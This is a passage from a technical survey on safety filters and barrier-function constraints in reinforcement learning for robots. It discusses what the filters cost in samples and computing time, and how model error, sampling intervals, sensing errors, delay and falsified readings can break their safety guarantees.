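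This version of the paper replaces four earlier ones and withdraws several of their conclusions. Kushwaha and Biron no longer hold that a hard constraint is essential, that adding L to the reward makes learning collapse, or that violations decline steadily during training. Their constraint is now elastic because the multiplier decays slightly at every update, so some violation can persist. They also found that when two simulators shared a process, a simulator call could alter the quadrotor under test, so the earlier numbers cannot be compared with the new ones. They state that none of the results guarantees stability on the real system, because the penalty acts on a model's predictions at recorded states.

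### Signs in the training logs

In the 2D task under the original limits, the average violation of the plain target stayed above its tolerance at every update after the warm-up. The multiplier rose to about 15 and stopped there only because of the leak. With the attainable target, the multiplier averaged at most 0.14 in any phase of training. BLAC has no leak, so its multiplier keeps growing when a condition cannot be met. Exploration noise can also keep the multiplier growing, so growth alone does not prove infeasibility. A shortfall that stops shrinking and always occurs in the same states is better evidence.

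A stuck agent's position hardly changes while L stays well above zero. No safety violations are recorded during this time, so a log that counts only violations won't show the problem. The reward may not show it either if the designer also rewards low effort.

The size of a filter's correction also helps detect a standstill. In the robot example, the correction stays at 4 m/s while the robot is stuck, cancelling the whole proposed velocity. A robot sliding around an obstacle also triggers the filter continuously, but it keeps moving, so constant corrections suggest a standstill only when there is no movement.

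To tell whether the conditions are impossible to satisfy or the actor is badly trained, one can take the suspicious states from the log and search for the action with the smallest total shortfall at each. Kushwaha and Biron did the equivalent for the decrease condition by computing L* for the states visited during training. If the smallest shortfall is zero, a suitable action exists under the model and the actor has not learned it. If it is positive, more training will not help, and the designer has to change L, the rates or the actuator limits, or decide which condition to relax.

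## What the constraints cost in samples, computing time and reward

Even when some action meets every condition, the constraints affect how much data the learner needs, how long each step takes to compute and how much reward the trained controller can earn. They can improve one of these and worsen another. In one experiment with a simulated quadrotor, training with a filter cut the steps needed for a given return by more than half but roughly doubled the computing time.

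### How constraints save and waste samples

A learner without constraints collects part of its data in states that a good controller never visits. If the program ends each episode at the first violation, the learner also collects less data per episode. Suppose an untrained controller has a 2% chance of a violation at each step, and a full episode has 200 steps. The average episode then lasts about 49 steps, and fewer than 2 in 100 reach the end, so the learner rarely gets data from the last part of the task. With a filter that prevents violations, every episode runs for all 200 steps.

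The decrease condition can save samples by giving the actor a direction at every step, even while the reward critic is poor. In the quadrotor tests of attainable decrease targets, this kind of penalty helped soft actor-critic learn more within the same number of steps. A badly chosen L wastes samples, for example by steering the robot towards an obstacle it should go around.

Constraints also limit the data available for learning. If the filter never lets a vehicle near the wall, the critic has no data from that region and must extrapolate its value estimates there. This does no harm while the filter stays on, but the learner needs new data if the filter is removed or the limit moves. Any Lyapunov critic, learned barrier or penalty critic must also be trained on data, and its early errors can push the actor's updates in the wrong direction.

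Action aliasing can waste an entire training run. In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) trained soft actor-critic on cart-pole tasks with the filter in the environment. Four of ten runs never learned, with returns staying at 32 or below, while the other six reached about 136. In one failed run, the filter turned 55% of the action range into a single action, and the critic's estimate varied by less than 0.001 over the whole range, compared with 1.14 in a successful run. All four failed runs recovered when Kushwaha and Biron penalized the filter's corrections.

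### A direct test of filtering during training

In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) tested whether a filter saves more samples than it wastes. They used a predictive safety filter, which accepts an action only if it can use a model to plan 20 safe steps after that action, ending in a known safe set. They changed training in three ways: they filtered the actions, penalised the squared correction with a weight α, and started episodes only from states where the filter could find a safe plan. They trained each version five times with proximal policy optimisation.

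The simulated quadrotor had to fly a figure-eight in five seconds and could earn a return of at most 250. The table compares two versions trained without the filter and two trained with all three changes.

| Training | Return, filter on | Return, filter off | Training steps with a violation | Time per training step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 200 | 222 | 82.8% | 2.3 ms |
| No filter, best penalty on violations | 210 | 222 | 67.0% | 2.8 ms |
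| All changes, α = 1 | 214 | 31 | 0.22% | 11.6 ms |
| All changes, α = 10 | 211 | 211 | 0.22% | 13.5 ms |

Training with action filtering and safe starts reached 80% of its final return in ten times fewer steps than standard training, and a return of 200 in 2.5 times fewer. Compared with baselines that penalized violations, these factors fell to 7 and 1.8. Each step took about five times as long, so relative to standard training, the filter roughly halved the computing time to the 80% mark but doubled the time to a return of 200.

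Safe starts alone also improved convergence significantly, so filtering the actions accounts for only part of the saving. The researchers let episodes continue after a violation in every version, so longer episodes don't explain the saving either. Ending episodes early had prevented the unfiltered learner from converging. Violation rates without a filter were high partly because the position limits were 5% tighter than the figure-eight, which meant that even a perfect flight would have violated them.

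Adding the filter only after training lowered the return from 222 to 200, because the actor had not been trained with it. Removing the filter from the version with α = 1 had a far worse effect. This matches the result of Yang and colleagues, whose actor, trained with only a filter, also failed far more often without it. With α = 10, removing the filter left the average return unchanged, but the results varied much more and some violations reappeared.

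For tests on a real Crazyflie, the researchers trained the controllers in a slower simulator that included the drone's internal software. Each training step took 14.4 ms without the filter and 16.4 ms with it, so the filter would reduce training time if it cut the number of steps by more than about 12%. Over five flights per version, the average return was 316 with α = 1, 264 for the plain baseline and 312 for a baseline with a penalty on violations. The much simpler penalty therefore achieved most of the gain.

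### When filtering does not lower the best reward

In the long run, a filter need not reduce reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for a perfect filter, which leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe action with a safe one. Here Ω is the largest set of states in which some policy can keep the system from ever failing, and an action taken in Ω is safe if every possible next state is also in Ω.

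Suppose that training starts in Ω, rewards are bounded, and the dynamics, reward and filter do not change over time. The theorem then has three parts:

- The system stays in Ω throughout training, whatever the actor proposes.
- An algorithm that converges on ordinary problems of this kind also converges with the filter in the environment.
- If a policy's return with the filter is within ε of the best possible filtered return, it is also within ε of the best return of any policy that never fails.

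The third part follows from the equation for the best value in the filtered environment:

V(x) = max over all u of { r(x, Φ(x, u)) + γ E[V(x′)] }

Here Φ(x, u) is the action the filter returns and x′ is the state that follows it. The filter returns only safe actions and leaves each safe action unchanged, so the values of Φ(x, u) over all u are exactly the safe actions. The equation is therefore the same as for a learner that may choose only safe actions. With γ < 1 it has a single bounded solution, so the best value with the filter equals the best value for that learner.

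The theorem's second part carries over an algorithm's existing convergence proof, along with its conditions, such as visiting every relevant state and action often enough. It does not prove convergence for neural networks where no proof existed, and it does not bound the number of samples. The theorem does not cover a filter that keeps updating its model during training, because that filter changes over time.

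### What "sufficiently permissive" requires

Oh and colleagues write in summary that a "sufficiently permissive" filter does not reduce the final reward. The theorem requires the filter to pass every action that keeps the system in Ω. A barrier filter with η < 1 generally blocks some of these actions. On the track, a vehicle at 8 m with a wall at 10 m can safely drive at 3 m/s for one step, but η = 0.1 limits it to 2 m/s. It then needs at least 14 steps to reach the goal at 9.5 m. With η = 1 and no limit on speed, it could reach the goal in one step. A barrier filter is perfect only if its model is exact, its safe set is all of Ω and η = 1.

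An overly conservative safe set can exclude the best path. Suppose a robot 0.6 m wide moves at up to 1 m/s and loses one point per second until it reaches its goal. The straight path to the goal is 6 m long and passes through a 1 m gap in a thin wall at the halfway point. The shortest way around the wall passes 4 m to the side and is 2 × √(3² + 4²) = 10 m long.

The robot fits through the gap with 0.2 m to spare on each side. If the designer requires a clearance of 0.19 m, the best return is −6. At 0.21 m, the filter blocks every attempt to use the gap, and the best return falls to −10. More training cannot recover the four points, and the learner collects no data that would reveal the loss. A designer can look for such losses by loosening the margin in a simulator and checking whether the best return jumps.

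### Why filtering helped more on Circle than on Goal

Oh and colleagues tested their theory on a simulated two-wheeled car in Safety Gymnasium, a set of standard tasks for safe reinforcement learning. In the Goal task, the car had to reach a fixed point without hitting four pillars or a surrounding wall. In the Circle task, it had to drive fast along a circle inside a square wall. They trained soft actor-critic with two learned filters. They compared it with soft actor-critic that ended an episode at each violation and with constrained policy optimisation, which limits an expected total cost. They trained each method five times.

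The rollout filter simulates the proposed action followed by up to 100 steps of a learned fallback policy, and accepts the action if the car can stop safely. It allowed no violations in either task. The value filter checks only a learned safety value, so it was faster to evaluate but allowed some violations, though fewer than the unfiltered methods.

On Goal, the filtered versions and plain soft actor-critic reached about the same return. On Circle, training with the rollout filter converged substantially faster and reached a higher return. Oh and colleagues suggest that the reward explains the difference. On Circle, driving faster raises the reward but makes hitting the wall more likely, so an unfiltered learner wastes many attempts on crashes. On Goal, the shortest path often avoids the obstacles, so the filter has less unsafe exploration to prevent.

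This explanation is plausible but incomplete. The value filter also prevented many crashes on Circle without a comparable speed-up, so the way a filter intervenes must matter too. Episodes that ended early may also have slowed the unfiltered learner. The rollout filter's higher return means that the learner found a better policy within its budget. The unfiltered car could have taken the same actions, so the filter did not make better driving possible.

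*Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extended the theorem to two-player games and tested it on simulated four-legged robots that tried to reach each other's end of a field. A robot lost if it fell, caused a collision or stepped off the field. Training with a filter gave a win rate of 76.5%. Adding the same filter to other controllers after training raised their share of violation-free games by up to 22 percentage points but changed their win rates by at most 7.4 points. In a version with an attacker and a defender, the win rate of the strongest of these controllers fell from 68% to 46%. *FAITH* (2026) also reports lower returns when the actor does not train with its filter.

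### The price of the limit and the price of the method

Comparing a filtered controller with an unconstrained one can overstate the reward lost to the filter, because the unconstrained controller may earn reward that no safe controller could. In Kushwaha and Biron's tests on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot with a speed limit, unconstrained soft actor-critic earned 10,194 but broke the limit in 98% of steps. The filtered version earned 2,710, a version with a penalty on violations earned 2,751, and one with a Lagrange multiplier earned 2,681. Since three different methods lost almost the same amount, the speed limit probably accounts for nearly all of the loss.

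The opposite error is to credit a filter with reward that comes from leaving some limits unenforced. In Kushwaha and Biron's simulation of a quadrotor following a path in three dimensions, the filtered version had a reward of 213, against 192 with the penalty and 204 with the multiplier. But the filter enforced only the minimum altitude. The filtered quadrotor never broke that limit in the standard tests, but it broke at least one other limit in 12.6% of steps, while the other two versions stayed within all of them.

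### Computing the filtered action

At 50 commands per second, a robot has 20 ms to compute each action, which is ample time to solve a small quadratic program. Training is more demanding, since running 4,096 simulations in parallel means solving 4,096 programs at every step. Yang and colleagues avoided this by using a single barrier constraint, for which the closed form is enough. *parallelcbf* (2026), a software library for parallel training, also uses the closed form for one obstacle but calls a solver for several.

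Mestres, Mousavi and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters and their Resource-Aware Computation*, extend the closed form to any number of constraints. Suppose one knows which constraints are active, meaning that the solution lies exactly on their boundaries. Collect them as the rows of Au ≥ b. With equal weights on all actions, the filtered action is

u = u₀ + Aᵀλ, with λ = (AAᵀ)⁻¹(b − Au₀)

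The formula gives the right answer if the rows are independent, no entry of λ is negative and u meets all the other constraints. The hard part is finding the active set. With 72 constraints and nine action dimensions, there are about 85 billion ways to choose nine constraints, which is too many to try.

The active set rarely changes from one step to the next, so the algorithm of Mestres and colleagues tries the previous set first and searches again only if the check fails. Suppose a robot's forward velocity must be at least −0.5 m/s because of an obstacle, and its sideways velocity at most 0.3 m/s because of a wall. For the proposal (−1, 0.4), both constraints are active and the formula returns (−0.5, 0.3). If the next proposal is (−0.2, 0.4), the same set gives a negative entry in λ, because the formula would speed the robot up towards the obstacle. The algorithm then finds that only the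 wall's constraint is active and returns (−0.2, 0.3).

In a simulation of three quadrotors among 16 obstacles, with 54 barrier constraints and 18 limits on the actions, the algorithm called the solver at only 112 of 2,000 steps. On average it was 6.74 times faster than solving the program at every step. It also shortened training on Yang and colleagues' navigation task with 4,096 parallel simulations, and the time saved grew with the number of obstacles. When the program has a solution and the active constraints are independent, the algorithm returns the same action as the solver.

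Faster solvers are another option. The solver in *CuPIQP* (Song, Schwan and colleagues, 2026) runs on a graphics processor and handles up to 16,384 quadratic programs at once. On robot joint-positioning problems, it was 1.3 to 4.3 times faster than an eight-core processor with batches of that size, but slower with small batches. It was not tested on barrier filters, whose programs are often smaller.

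Treating the filter as part of the policy takes more computing time than treating it as part of the environment, because training must also filter the actions in the critic's target and differentiate through the result. Markgraf and colleagues measured 3 to 12 times the computing time. Filtering every target action slowed Kushwaha and Biron's training about sixfold. When Song and colleagues trained a predictive controller, however, differentiation took only about 5% of the time, and solving the optimization programs took most of the rest. Putting the constraints in the actor's loss removes the need for a solver, which is one reason NLBAC trained two to nine times faster than SAC-RCBF.

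### Which samples count

A learning curve usually shows only the steps taken while the main actor trains. The table lists other data that three of the studies used.

| Study | Steps on the learning curve | Other data |
|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues | 100,000 on Goal and 150,000 on Circle, all simulated | 2 million steps to train the safety policy, and up to 100 simulated steps for each rollout check |
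| Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues | Simulated flights | Random actions to measure model error, and unfiltered flights to fit a model for the Crazyflie tests |
| Kushwaha and Biron | 200,000 to 500,000 simulated steps for soft actor-critic on the cart-pole and quadrotor tasks | Recorded episodes with added random actions to fit the filter's model |

Training the safety policy took 13 to 20 times as many steps as training on the tasks themselves. A designer can reuse the filter for other tasks if the dynamics and the definition of failure stay the same. If it saved 50,000 steps per task, it would take 40 tasks to save as many steps as its own training used. The filter is more worthwhile if it is trained in a simulator and saves steps on a real robot, where each step takes more time and risks damage. None of the three studies trained its actor on a real robot, so their savings on hardware are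 still projections.

Collecting data for a model can also be unsafe. Kushwaha and Biron needed large random actions to learn how the motors affect the quadrotor, which made episodes more likely to go out of control. The model in Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues' Crazyflie filter came from flights without a filter. A claim of safe training should therefore account for violations during data collection.

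### What to measure before claiming a gain

Results also vary between training runs. Markgraf and colleagues averaged the middle half of their results, which keeps one failed run from dominating the comparison, and reported a 95% interval. The measurements below should be summarized the same way.

| Measurement | How to take it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Violations during training | Count limits with and without a barrier separately, and include data collection for the model | A filter can protect the altitude while the quadrotor breaks its speed limit |
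| Steps to a set return | Use the same return for every method, and list real, simulated and model-fitting steps separately | A target of 80% of each method's own final return is easier for a method that ends up worse |
| Wall-clock time | Measure the time to that return on the same hardware, including the time to build the filter | With 2.5 times fewer steps, training can still take twice as long |
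| Return with the filter on and off | Test every controller both ways, including those trained without a filter | A return of 214 with the filter can fall to 31 without it |

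## How model error, sampling and sensing break the guarantee

A safety filter can solve its quadratic program correctly at every step and still let the system leave the safe set. The proof of forward invariance assumes that the model correctly predicts the next state, that the barrier condition holds throughout each step and that the filter receives the true state. These assumptions hold only approximately on a real robot, and each kind of error shows up differently in the data.

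### A small push at every step

Suppose the vehicle on the track sets its speed directly, with η = 0.1, and a painted line replaces the wall so that the vehicle can cross it. An unmodelled slope pushes the vehicle 0.02 m towards the line at every step. The filter lets the predicted h fall to 0.9h, and the push takes off another 0.02 m. If the controller uses its full allowance,

hₖ₊₁ = 0.9 hₖ − 0.02

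The value of h stops changing when h = 0.9h − 0.02, which gives h = −0.02/0.1 = −0.2. Starting 2 m away, the vehicle crosses the line at the 23rd step and settles 0.2 m past it, where the filter backs it up by 0.02 m per step and the push cancels this. A push of w per step leads to an intrusion of w/η, the same bound as for slack in the filter of Cheng and colleagues.

The repair is to add the largest possible push, W, to the condition:

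predicted h(next state) ≥ (1 − η) h(state) + W

The true h is at most W below the prediction, so it still meets the original barrier condition and the original proof applies. The drawback is that, when there is no push, the vehicle settles where h = 0.9h + 0.02, which is 0.2 m short of the line. With η = 0.5, both distances shrink to 4 cm. A small η corrects a persistent error slowly, even though it looks cautious.

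To detect model error, one can subtract the predicted h from the measured h after each step. If the differences average about zero, they are probably noise. An average of −0.02 m suggests that the model omits a force.

Tightening the condition can also leave no permitted action. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control* (2024) warns that even an infinitesimal tightening may do this. For example, when the braking vehicle uses h = z − v²/6, full braking at 3 m/s² only keeps h constant, so no action on the boundary can make h rise by W. The designer can hold some braking in reserve by computing h with 2.5 m/s² instead. Full braking then raises h at a rate of 0.2v, which covers a loss of up to 0.5 m/s² in braking, but the vehicle has to keep 3.2 m from the wall at 4 m/s instead of 2.67 m.

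### Bounds from a Gaussian process

A fixed bound W has to cover the largest error at any state. The 2019 filter of Cheng and colleagues instead bounds the error at each state x by a multiple of σ(x), the standard deviation of the Gaussian process's estimate μ(x). *Safe and Efficient Reinforcement Learning Using Disturbance-Observer-Based Control Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan, 2022) criticises that filter for choosing the multiple from the desired confidence level alone, which can underestimate the error when data are scarce.

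Gutierrez and Hoagg (2025), in *Control Barrier Functions With Real-Time Gaussian Process Modeling*, use a bound that holds at every state. For each component d of the unknown dynamics,

|μ(x) − d(x)| ≤ σ(x) √(b² − yᵀΩ⁻¹y + p)

Here y contains the p measurements of d, and Ω is the matrix of similarities between the measured states, with the noise level added to its diagonal. The constant b bounds the size and roughness of d, measured by the Gaussian process's norm. With b = 2 and p = 100, the multiplier can be as large as 10.2, compared with 2 in the 2019 filter.

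The bound involves no probability, but the designer must know b and a hard limit on the measurement noise. No finite set of data can establish b, because a function can pass through every measured point and still vary sharply between them. The bound also covers only errors that depend on the state, which excludes weak brakes because they change the effect of the action.

Gutierrez and Hoagg keep the amount of computation the model needs fixed by discarding one old measurement for each new one, preferably one that closely resembles the rest. An update then takes time proportional to p², while recomputing the model would take time proportional to p³.

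Castañeda, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Safe Online Learning with Control Barrier Functions*, include errors in the action's effect and bound both the barrier and the decrease condition. Their multiplier is

√(2b² + 300 κ ln³((N + 1)/δ))

where N is the number of measurements, δ the permitted probability of failure and κ the most information that the measurements could provide. With N = 100, δ = 0.05 and κ = 1, it is at least 364. Unless σ is tiny, so wide a margin would forbid almost every action. A designer who picks a smaller multiplier gets a usable filter but loses the theorem.

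An error in the brake model matters more the harder the vehicle brakes, so this σ grows with the action. Suppose one unit of braking raises the predicted rate of change of h by 1 and the margin by 1.2. Each unit of braking then lowers the guaranteed rate by 0.2, and a vehicle that needs to brake has no action that satisfies the safety condition. Castañeda and colleagues therefore monitor the uncertainty along a safe direction and take new measurements in that direction before the uncertainty gets too large. In their cruise control example, the controller learns how the car responds to braking while the car ahead is still far away. The safe set then stays forward invariant with the chosen probability, even in regions without earlier data, provided that h is valid for the true system.

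Zhao and colleagues put only the predicted mean into BLAC's constraints. If the prediction errors are symmetric, an action that just meets the predicted condition fails the true one about half the time. The mean of a standard Gaussian process also returns to zero far from any data, so the program then uses the nominal model with no added margin. Using the mean may make violations rarer, but it does not bound them.

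### Estimating the disturbance while it acts

A disturbance observer needs no training data. It runs the nominal model alongside the real system and compares the two states. Every T seconds it updates its estimate to

d̂ = −a x̃ / (e^(aT) − 1)

where x̃ is the predicted state minus the measured one and a is a positive constant. For short intervals, this is roughly the missing distance divided by the time.

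A push of 0.02 m per 0.1 s step is a disturbance of 0.2 m/s. With a = 1 and T = 0.1 s, the observer's estimate after the first step is 0.181 m/s. If the filter adds this estimate to the model, the vehicle settles about 2 cm past the line instead of 20 cm. To remove the last 2 cm, the filter must also subtract a bound on the estimation error.

Cheng, Zhao and Hovakimyan use a bound that approaches zero as T does. It requires known limits on the disturbance's size and on how quickly it varies with the state. Measurement noise limits how short T can be, since a 1 mm error over 0.01 s looks like a disturbance of 0.1 m/s. They found the bound conservative and suggest choosing a tighter one from simulations, which would replace the proven bound with an empirical one.

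They combined the observer with soft actor-critic and compared it with the 2019 Gaussian-process filter. On a simulated unicycle, the observer version never violated a limit, while the Gaussian-process filter had a violation rate of 12% in the first 50 episodes. The table shows the violation rates for a simulated quadrotor that had to stay inside a circle.

| Training episodes | Observer | Gaussian process | Gaussian process, pre-trained actor |
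|---|---|---|---|
| 1–500 | 15.8% | 91.4% | 30.8% |
| 501–1,000 | 2.6% | 79.6% | 22.8% |
| 1,001–1,500 | 0.2% | 59.8% | 20.0% |
| 1,501–2,000 | 0.0% | 40.4% | 7.8% |

The observer's estimates were within 5% from the start, so estimation error probably does not explain its early violations. The researchers chose h without considering the rotors' thrust limit, and they acknowledge that h may not be a valid barrier function under that limit. The comparison is also weak evidence about Gaussian processes with a sound error bound, because the baseline used the multiplier that the researchers criticise.

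The error of Raguse and colleagues' observer settles below the disturbance's maximum rate of change divided by the observer's gain. Their disturbance includes the modelling error in the action's effect, so a sudden change in the action also causes a sudden change in the disturbance. An actor that draws a new random action at every step could therefore break the assumption that the disturbance's rate of change is bounded. Their own network is less likely to do so because it outputs rates of change that the controller integrates.

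### Learning the error in both conditions

Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning for Safety-Critical Control under Model Uncertainty*, learn how model error changes the two conditions themselves. However many variables the state has, h and L each have a single rate of change. For a control-affine system, model error alters that rate by

e₀(x) + e₁(x) u

A network outputs the corrections e₀ and e₁ for each condition, and a quadratic program uses the corrected rates of change to choose the action. The learner's reward increases as the corrected rates get closer to the observed rates, computed from successive values of h and L. For a higher relative degree, the network corrects the derivative in which the action first appears.

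The method was tested on RABBIT, a simulated two-legged robot whose masses and inertias were twice those in the nominal model. It had to walk on randomly spaced stepping stones without slipping. With the uncorrected program, the robot broke the step-length limits after 5.6 steps on average over ten runs. With the learned corrections, it completed a 20-step test within all limits.

The trained controller also handled a change that was not part of its training, a weight of 43 to 72 kg added to the torso of a 32 kg robot whose own masses were unchanged. Because even the lowest reported weight exceeds the robot's own mass, the network may have learned to correct for a heavy robot without learning to estimate how heavy it is.

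The method assumes that the nominal L is also valid for the real system and that the relative degree is the same. The nominal controller must also keep the robot upright long enough to collect data. When the true masses were 0.7 times the nominal ones, training succeeded even though the nominal controller failed after one step. At 0.5 times, the nominal controller failed within 0.06 s, and training failed too. The learned corrections have no error bound, so the filter has no margin for the network's errors.

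### What happens during a step

Even a perfect model does not remove the error that comes from acting at intervals. The training filter of Yang and colleagues enforces the continuous-time condition ∇h·v ≥ −αh, but the simulator holds each velocity v for a time Δt. The actual h after the step differs from the linear prediction h + Δt ∇h·v. Let μ(Δt) be the largest such difference (it is unrelated to the mean of a Gaussian process). Then

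hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − αΔt) hₖ − μ(Δt)

This has the same form as the equation for the push, and it leads to their theorem:

hₖ ≥ (1 − αΔt)ᵏ h₀ − μ(Δt)/(αΔt)

So h can fall below zero by at most μ(Δt)/(αΔt). Suppose a robot must stay within 1 m of a point, with h = 1 − |q|², where q is its position relative to that point. Over one step at velocity v, h differs from its linear prediction by |Δt v|². With speeds up to 1 m/s and α = 1 per second, μ(Δt) = Δt², so the bound is Δt. This is 0.1 for steps of 0.1 s and 0.01 for steps of 0.01 s.

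A robot can reach this bound. If it circles at full speed and only just meets the condition, it can stay at h = −0.1, which is 4.9 cm outside the circle. In each step it heads slightly inwards to meet the condition, and its straight path carries it back out. With 0.01 s steps, it is 0.5 cm outside.

The theorem assumes that the robot moves at exactly the commanded velocity and stays within some bounded region. Its guarantee covers only the moments when the controller acts. Safety between those moments depends on which condition the controller enforces and on the shape of h. For a round obstacle with h equal to the distance from its surface, the continuous-time condition keeps h non-negative throughout the step. The discrete-time condition constrains h only at the end of the step, so at 10 m/s with 0.1 s steps, a vehicle can start and finish a step on the edge of an obstacle of radius 1 m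 but cut 13 cm into it in between.

Halving the time step in a simulator while keeping α fixed helps identify the cause of a violation. In these examples, this halves the sampling error but doesn't change the intrusion from a steady push. The designer can then shorten the steps or add μ(Δt)/Δt to the right-hand side of the condition. According to Yang and colleagues, steps of 0.01 s or less are typically short enough for continuous-time filters in training.

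### The right action for the wrong state

If a sensor overestimates the vehicle's distance from the line by 0.4 m, the filter lets the reported distance shrink to zero, and the vehicle ends up 0.4 m past the line. Changing η does not prevent this. Cosner, Singletary and colleagues (2021), in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, simulated an error of this size on a Segway, a two-wheeled balancing vehicle, with a desired speed of 1 m/s. The Segway left the safe set after 3 s when the filter ignored measurement error.

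The filter's log shows no violation in such a case because it records h at the estimated state. A disturbance observer also misses a constant offset, since the predicted and measured movements agree. Detecting the offset requires an independent measurement, such as motion capture or a contact sensor.

The repair by Cosner and colleagues builds on *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2020). If the estimate is within ε of the true state, the controller must satisfy

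∇h·f + ∇h·g u − ε (A + B‖u‖) ≥ −c h

with everything evaluated at the estimate. A limits how quickly ∇h·f and ch can change with the state, and B does the same for ∇h·g. A Lipschitz continuous controller that meets this condition keeps the true state safe, and the optimisation problem remains convex. On the track, the condition amounts to subtracting ε from the measured distance.

The measurement-robust condition is stricter near an obstacle, because a position error also changes which direction is safe. Suppose a robot's estimated position is 1 m from a round obstacle of radius 1 m, with c = 0.5 per second. With exact measurements, the robot may approach at up to 0.5 m/s. With ε = 0.4 m, A = 0.5 and B = 1, the limit drops to 0.21 m/s. If ε = 1 m and the robot is half a metre closer, no velocity satisfies the condition. A valid h may therefore have no measurement-robust version.

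*Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) compares two families of robust filters. The first checks safety at the estimated position and adds a margin, but tends to allow collisions as the error grows. The second requires one action that is safe at every position the robot could be in. A robot heading straight for an obstacle may not know which side of the obstacle's centre it is on, so neither steering left nor steering right is safe from every possible position, and the filter becomes too cautious.

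Their compromise uses the worst case over all possible positions for the part of the condition that does not depend on the action, and the estimated position for the rest. In the example with ε = 0.4 m, this limits the approach speed to 0.3 m/s. A separate check then tests whether the chosen action is safe at every possible position. A straight approach at 0.3 m/s passes, but adding 0.4 m/s of sideways speed makes it fail, because at some possible positions the sideways movement also brings the robot closer to the obstacle.

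Rober and colleagues also train a network to replace the worst-case calculation, then adjust it in simulated runs so that it intervenes less, but the network has no safety guarantee. In simulations of a simple planar vehicle and a quadrotor, both versions of the filter prevented collisions, while earlier robust filters either failed or were overly conservative.

### Delay

A delayed measurement is a sensing error that grows with speed. Suppose the filter on the track receives each position one step late. If the controller uses its full allowance,

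hₖ₊₁ = hₖ − η hₖ₋₁

Starting from rest 2 m from the line with η = 0.5, the vehicle is 1 m from the line after one step, on it after two and 0.5 m past it after three. With η = 0.1 it never crosses. On this track, the vehicle crosses only when η is above 0.25. η should therefore be small to handle delay but large to handle a steady push, so raising it to correct for a push can cause a new violation.

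Delay causes a position error in the data that is proportional to the vehicle's speed. The controller can compensate by using the model to predict the current state from the old measurement and the actions sent since, but the prediction then includes the model's error over the length of the delay.

### Falsified readings

The measurement-robust condition holds for any error within ε, including one that an attacker chooses. However, a designer who estimates ε from normal operation has no reason to expect an attacker to stay within it. Rober and colleagues note that adversarial attacks on learned perception models can cause substantial errors. If an attacker makes the line appear 1 m farther away than it is, a vehicle with a 0.4 m margin ends up 0.6 m past the line.

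A sudden shift is easy to spot, since a jump of 1 m in 0.1 s would mean an extra speed of 10 m/s. A shift that grows by 1 cm/s takes 100 seconds to reach the same size and can go undetected in ordinary noise. A disturbance observer makes this slow attack slightly worse because the drift looks like a push away from the line, so the filter permits a higher speed.

An attack on the actor's observations is less dangerous if the filter has its own sensors, because the filter still corrects a bad action the actor proposes. If both use the same camera, one false image misleads both. A controller that runs without a filter, like the humanoid controller of Yang and colleagues, has nothing to correct the actor's bad actions. An attacker can also make a filter stop a robot in open space by shifting the readings so that a safe state looks unsafe.

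### Simplified models of complicated robots

A humanoid robot has too many joints for a designer to write a barrier function h for its full state. Yang and colleagues instead use reduced-order models, treating the robot as a point with a planar velocity when it avoids obstacles and as a moving foot when it climbs stairs. Any proof based on these models covers only the simplified state.

The robot's legs have to produce the velocity that the point model assumes. If the actual velocity is off by up to 0.2 m/s, the error acts like a push, and with α = 1 per second the robot can end up 0.2 m past the boundary. The designer can measure this tracking error and include it in W, but that does not cover failures outside the simplified state. For example, the robot can fall over while it is well clear of every obstacle and h stays positive.

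### From simulator to hardware

In a simulator, a designer can choose the size of every error, but on hardware the errors all occur together and their sizes are unknown. Kalaria, Lin and Dolan (2024), in *Disturbance Observer-based Control Barrier Functions with Residual Model Learning*, trained a small racing car to drive back and forth past a circular hazard in an arena 4.2 m wide. The car first learned in simulation to reach its goals and avoid the walls, then learned about the hazard on hardware, with ten minutes of training for each method. Their filter combines a learned correction to the model with a disturbance observer.

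| Barrier filter | Time steps with a violation, per trip | Time per trip |
|---|---|---|
| None | 146.1 | 5.42 s |
| Learned correction | 7.33 | 3.42 s |
| Observer | 2.60 | 3.47 s |
| Both | 2.07 | 3.37 s |

Every filter cut violations by about 95% or more and made the trips faster. With so little driving per method, the difference between 2.60 and 2.07 could be chance. No filter prevented all violations. The condition Kalaria and colleagues give for their filter adds the estimated disturbance without subtracting an error margin, which may be part of the reason. The averages include no filter with an uncorrected model, so they do not show how much the corrections themselves helped.

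Rober and colleagues provide the clearest hardware comparison for sensing errors. Their four-legged Unitree Go2 estimated its position from its own movements, and the estimate drifted. The robot hit an obstacle when using a standard barrier filter but crossed the obstacle field with their learned margin. The simulated runs used to adjust the network had a constant offset rather than drift, so the method also coped with a kind of error it had not trained on. Cosner and colleagues demonstrated their filter on a real Segway with a stereo camera.

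Yang and colleagues argue instead that estimation errors make filters hard to use on a real robot, and that a network can learn safe actions from noisy observations. Their humanoid trials support this in the situations tested. But the network relies on the same noisy sensors, and without a filter, a designer has no safety condition to add a margin to. The Go2 result suggests that a filter can work with poor position estimates if its margin accounts for the error.

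For aircraft, the evidence from Raguse and colleagues still comes from simulation. Their network trained for 130 million steps, or about 30 days of flight at 0.02 s per step, so training in the air was unrealistic. They varied the aircraft's properties during training and gave the network its last four observations so it could infer how the current aircraft behaves. This prepares the network for the variations in the simulator but gives no bound for an aircraft outside that range.

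Margins for separate errors also add up. On the track, a push of 0.02 m per step requires a margin of 0.2 m, and a sensor error of 0.4 m requires another 0.4 m. If neither error occurs, the vehicle stops 0.6 m from the line. Its goal is 0.5 m from the line, so the barrier condition and the decrease condition conflict even though the path is clear. Halving the sensor error would reduce the total margin to 0.4 m, so the vehicle could reach the goal.

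## Checking a trained controller

After training, one can examine the controller with its weights fixed. The weakest evidence is a series of test runs without a violation, and the strongest is a proof that covers every state in a region. A proof applies only to the model of the system it uses, so the real system still needs test runs.

### What a clean test record supports

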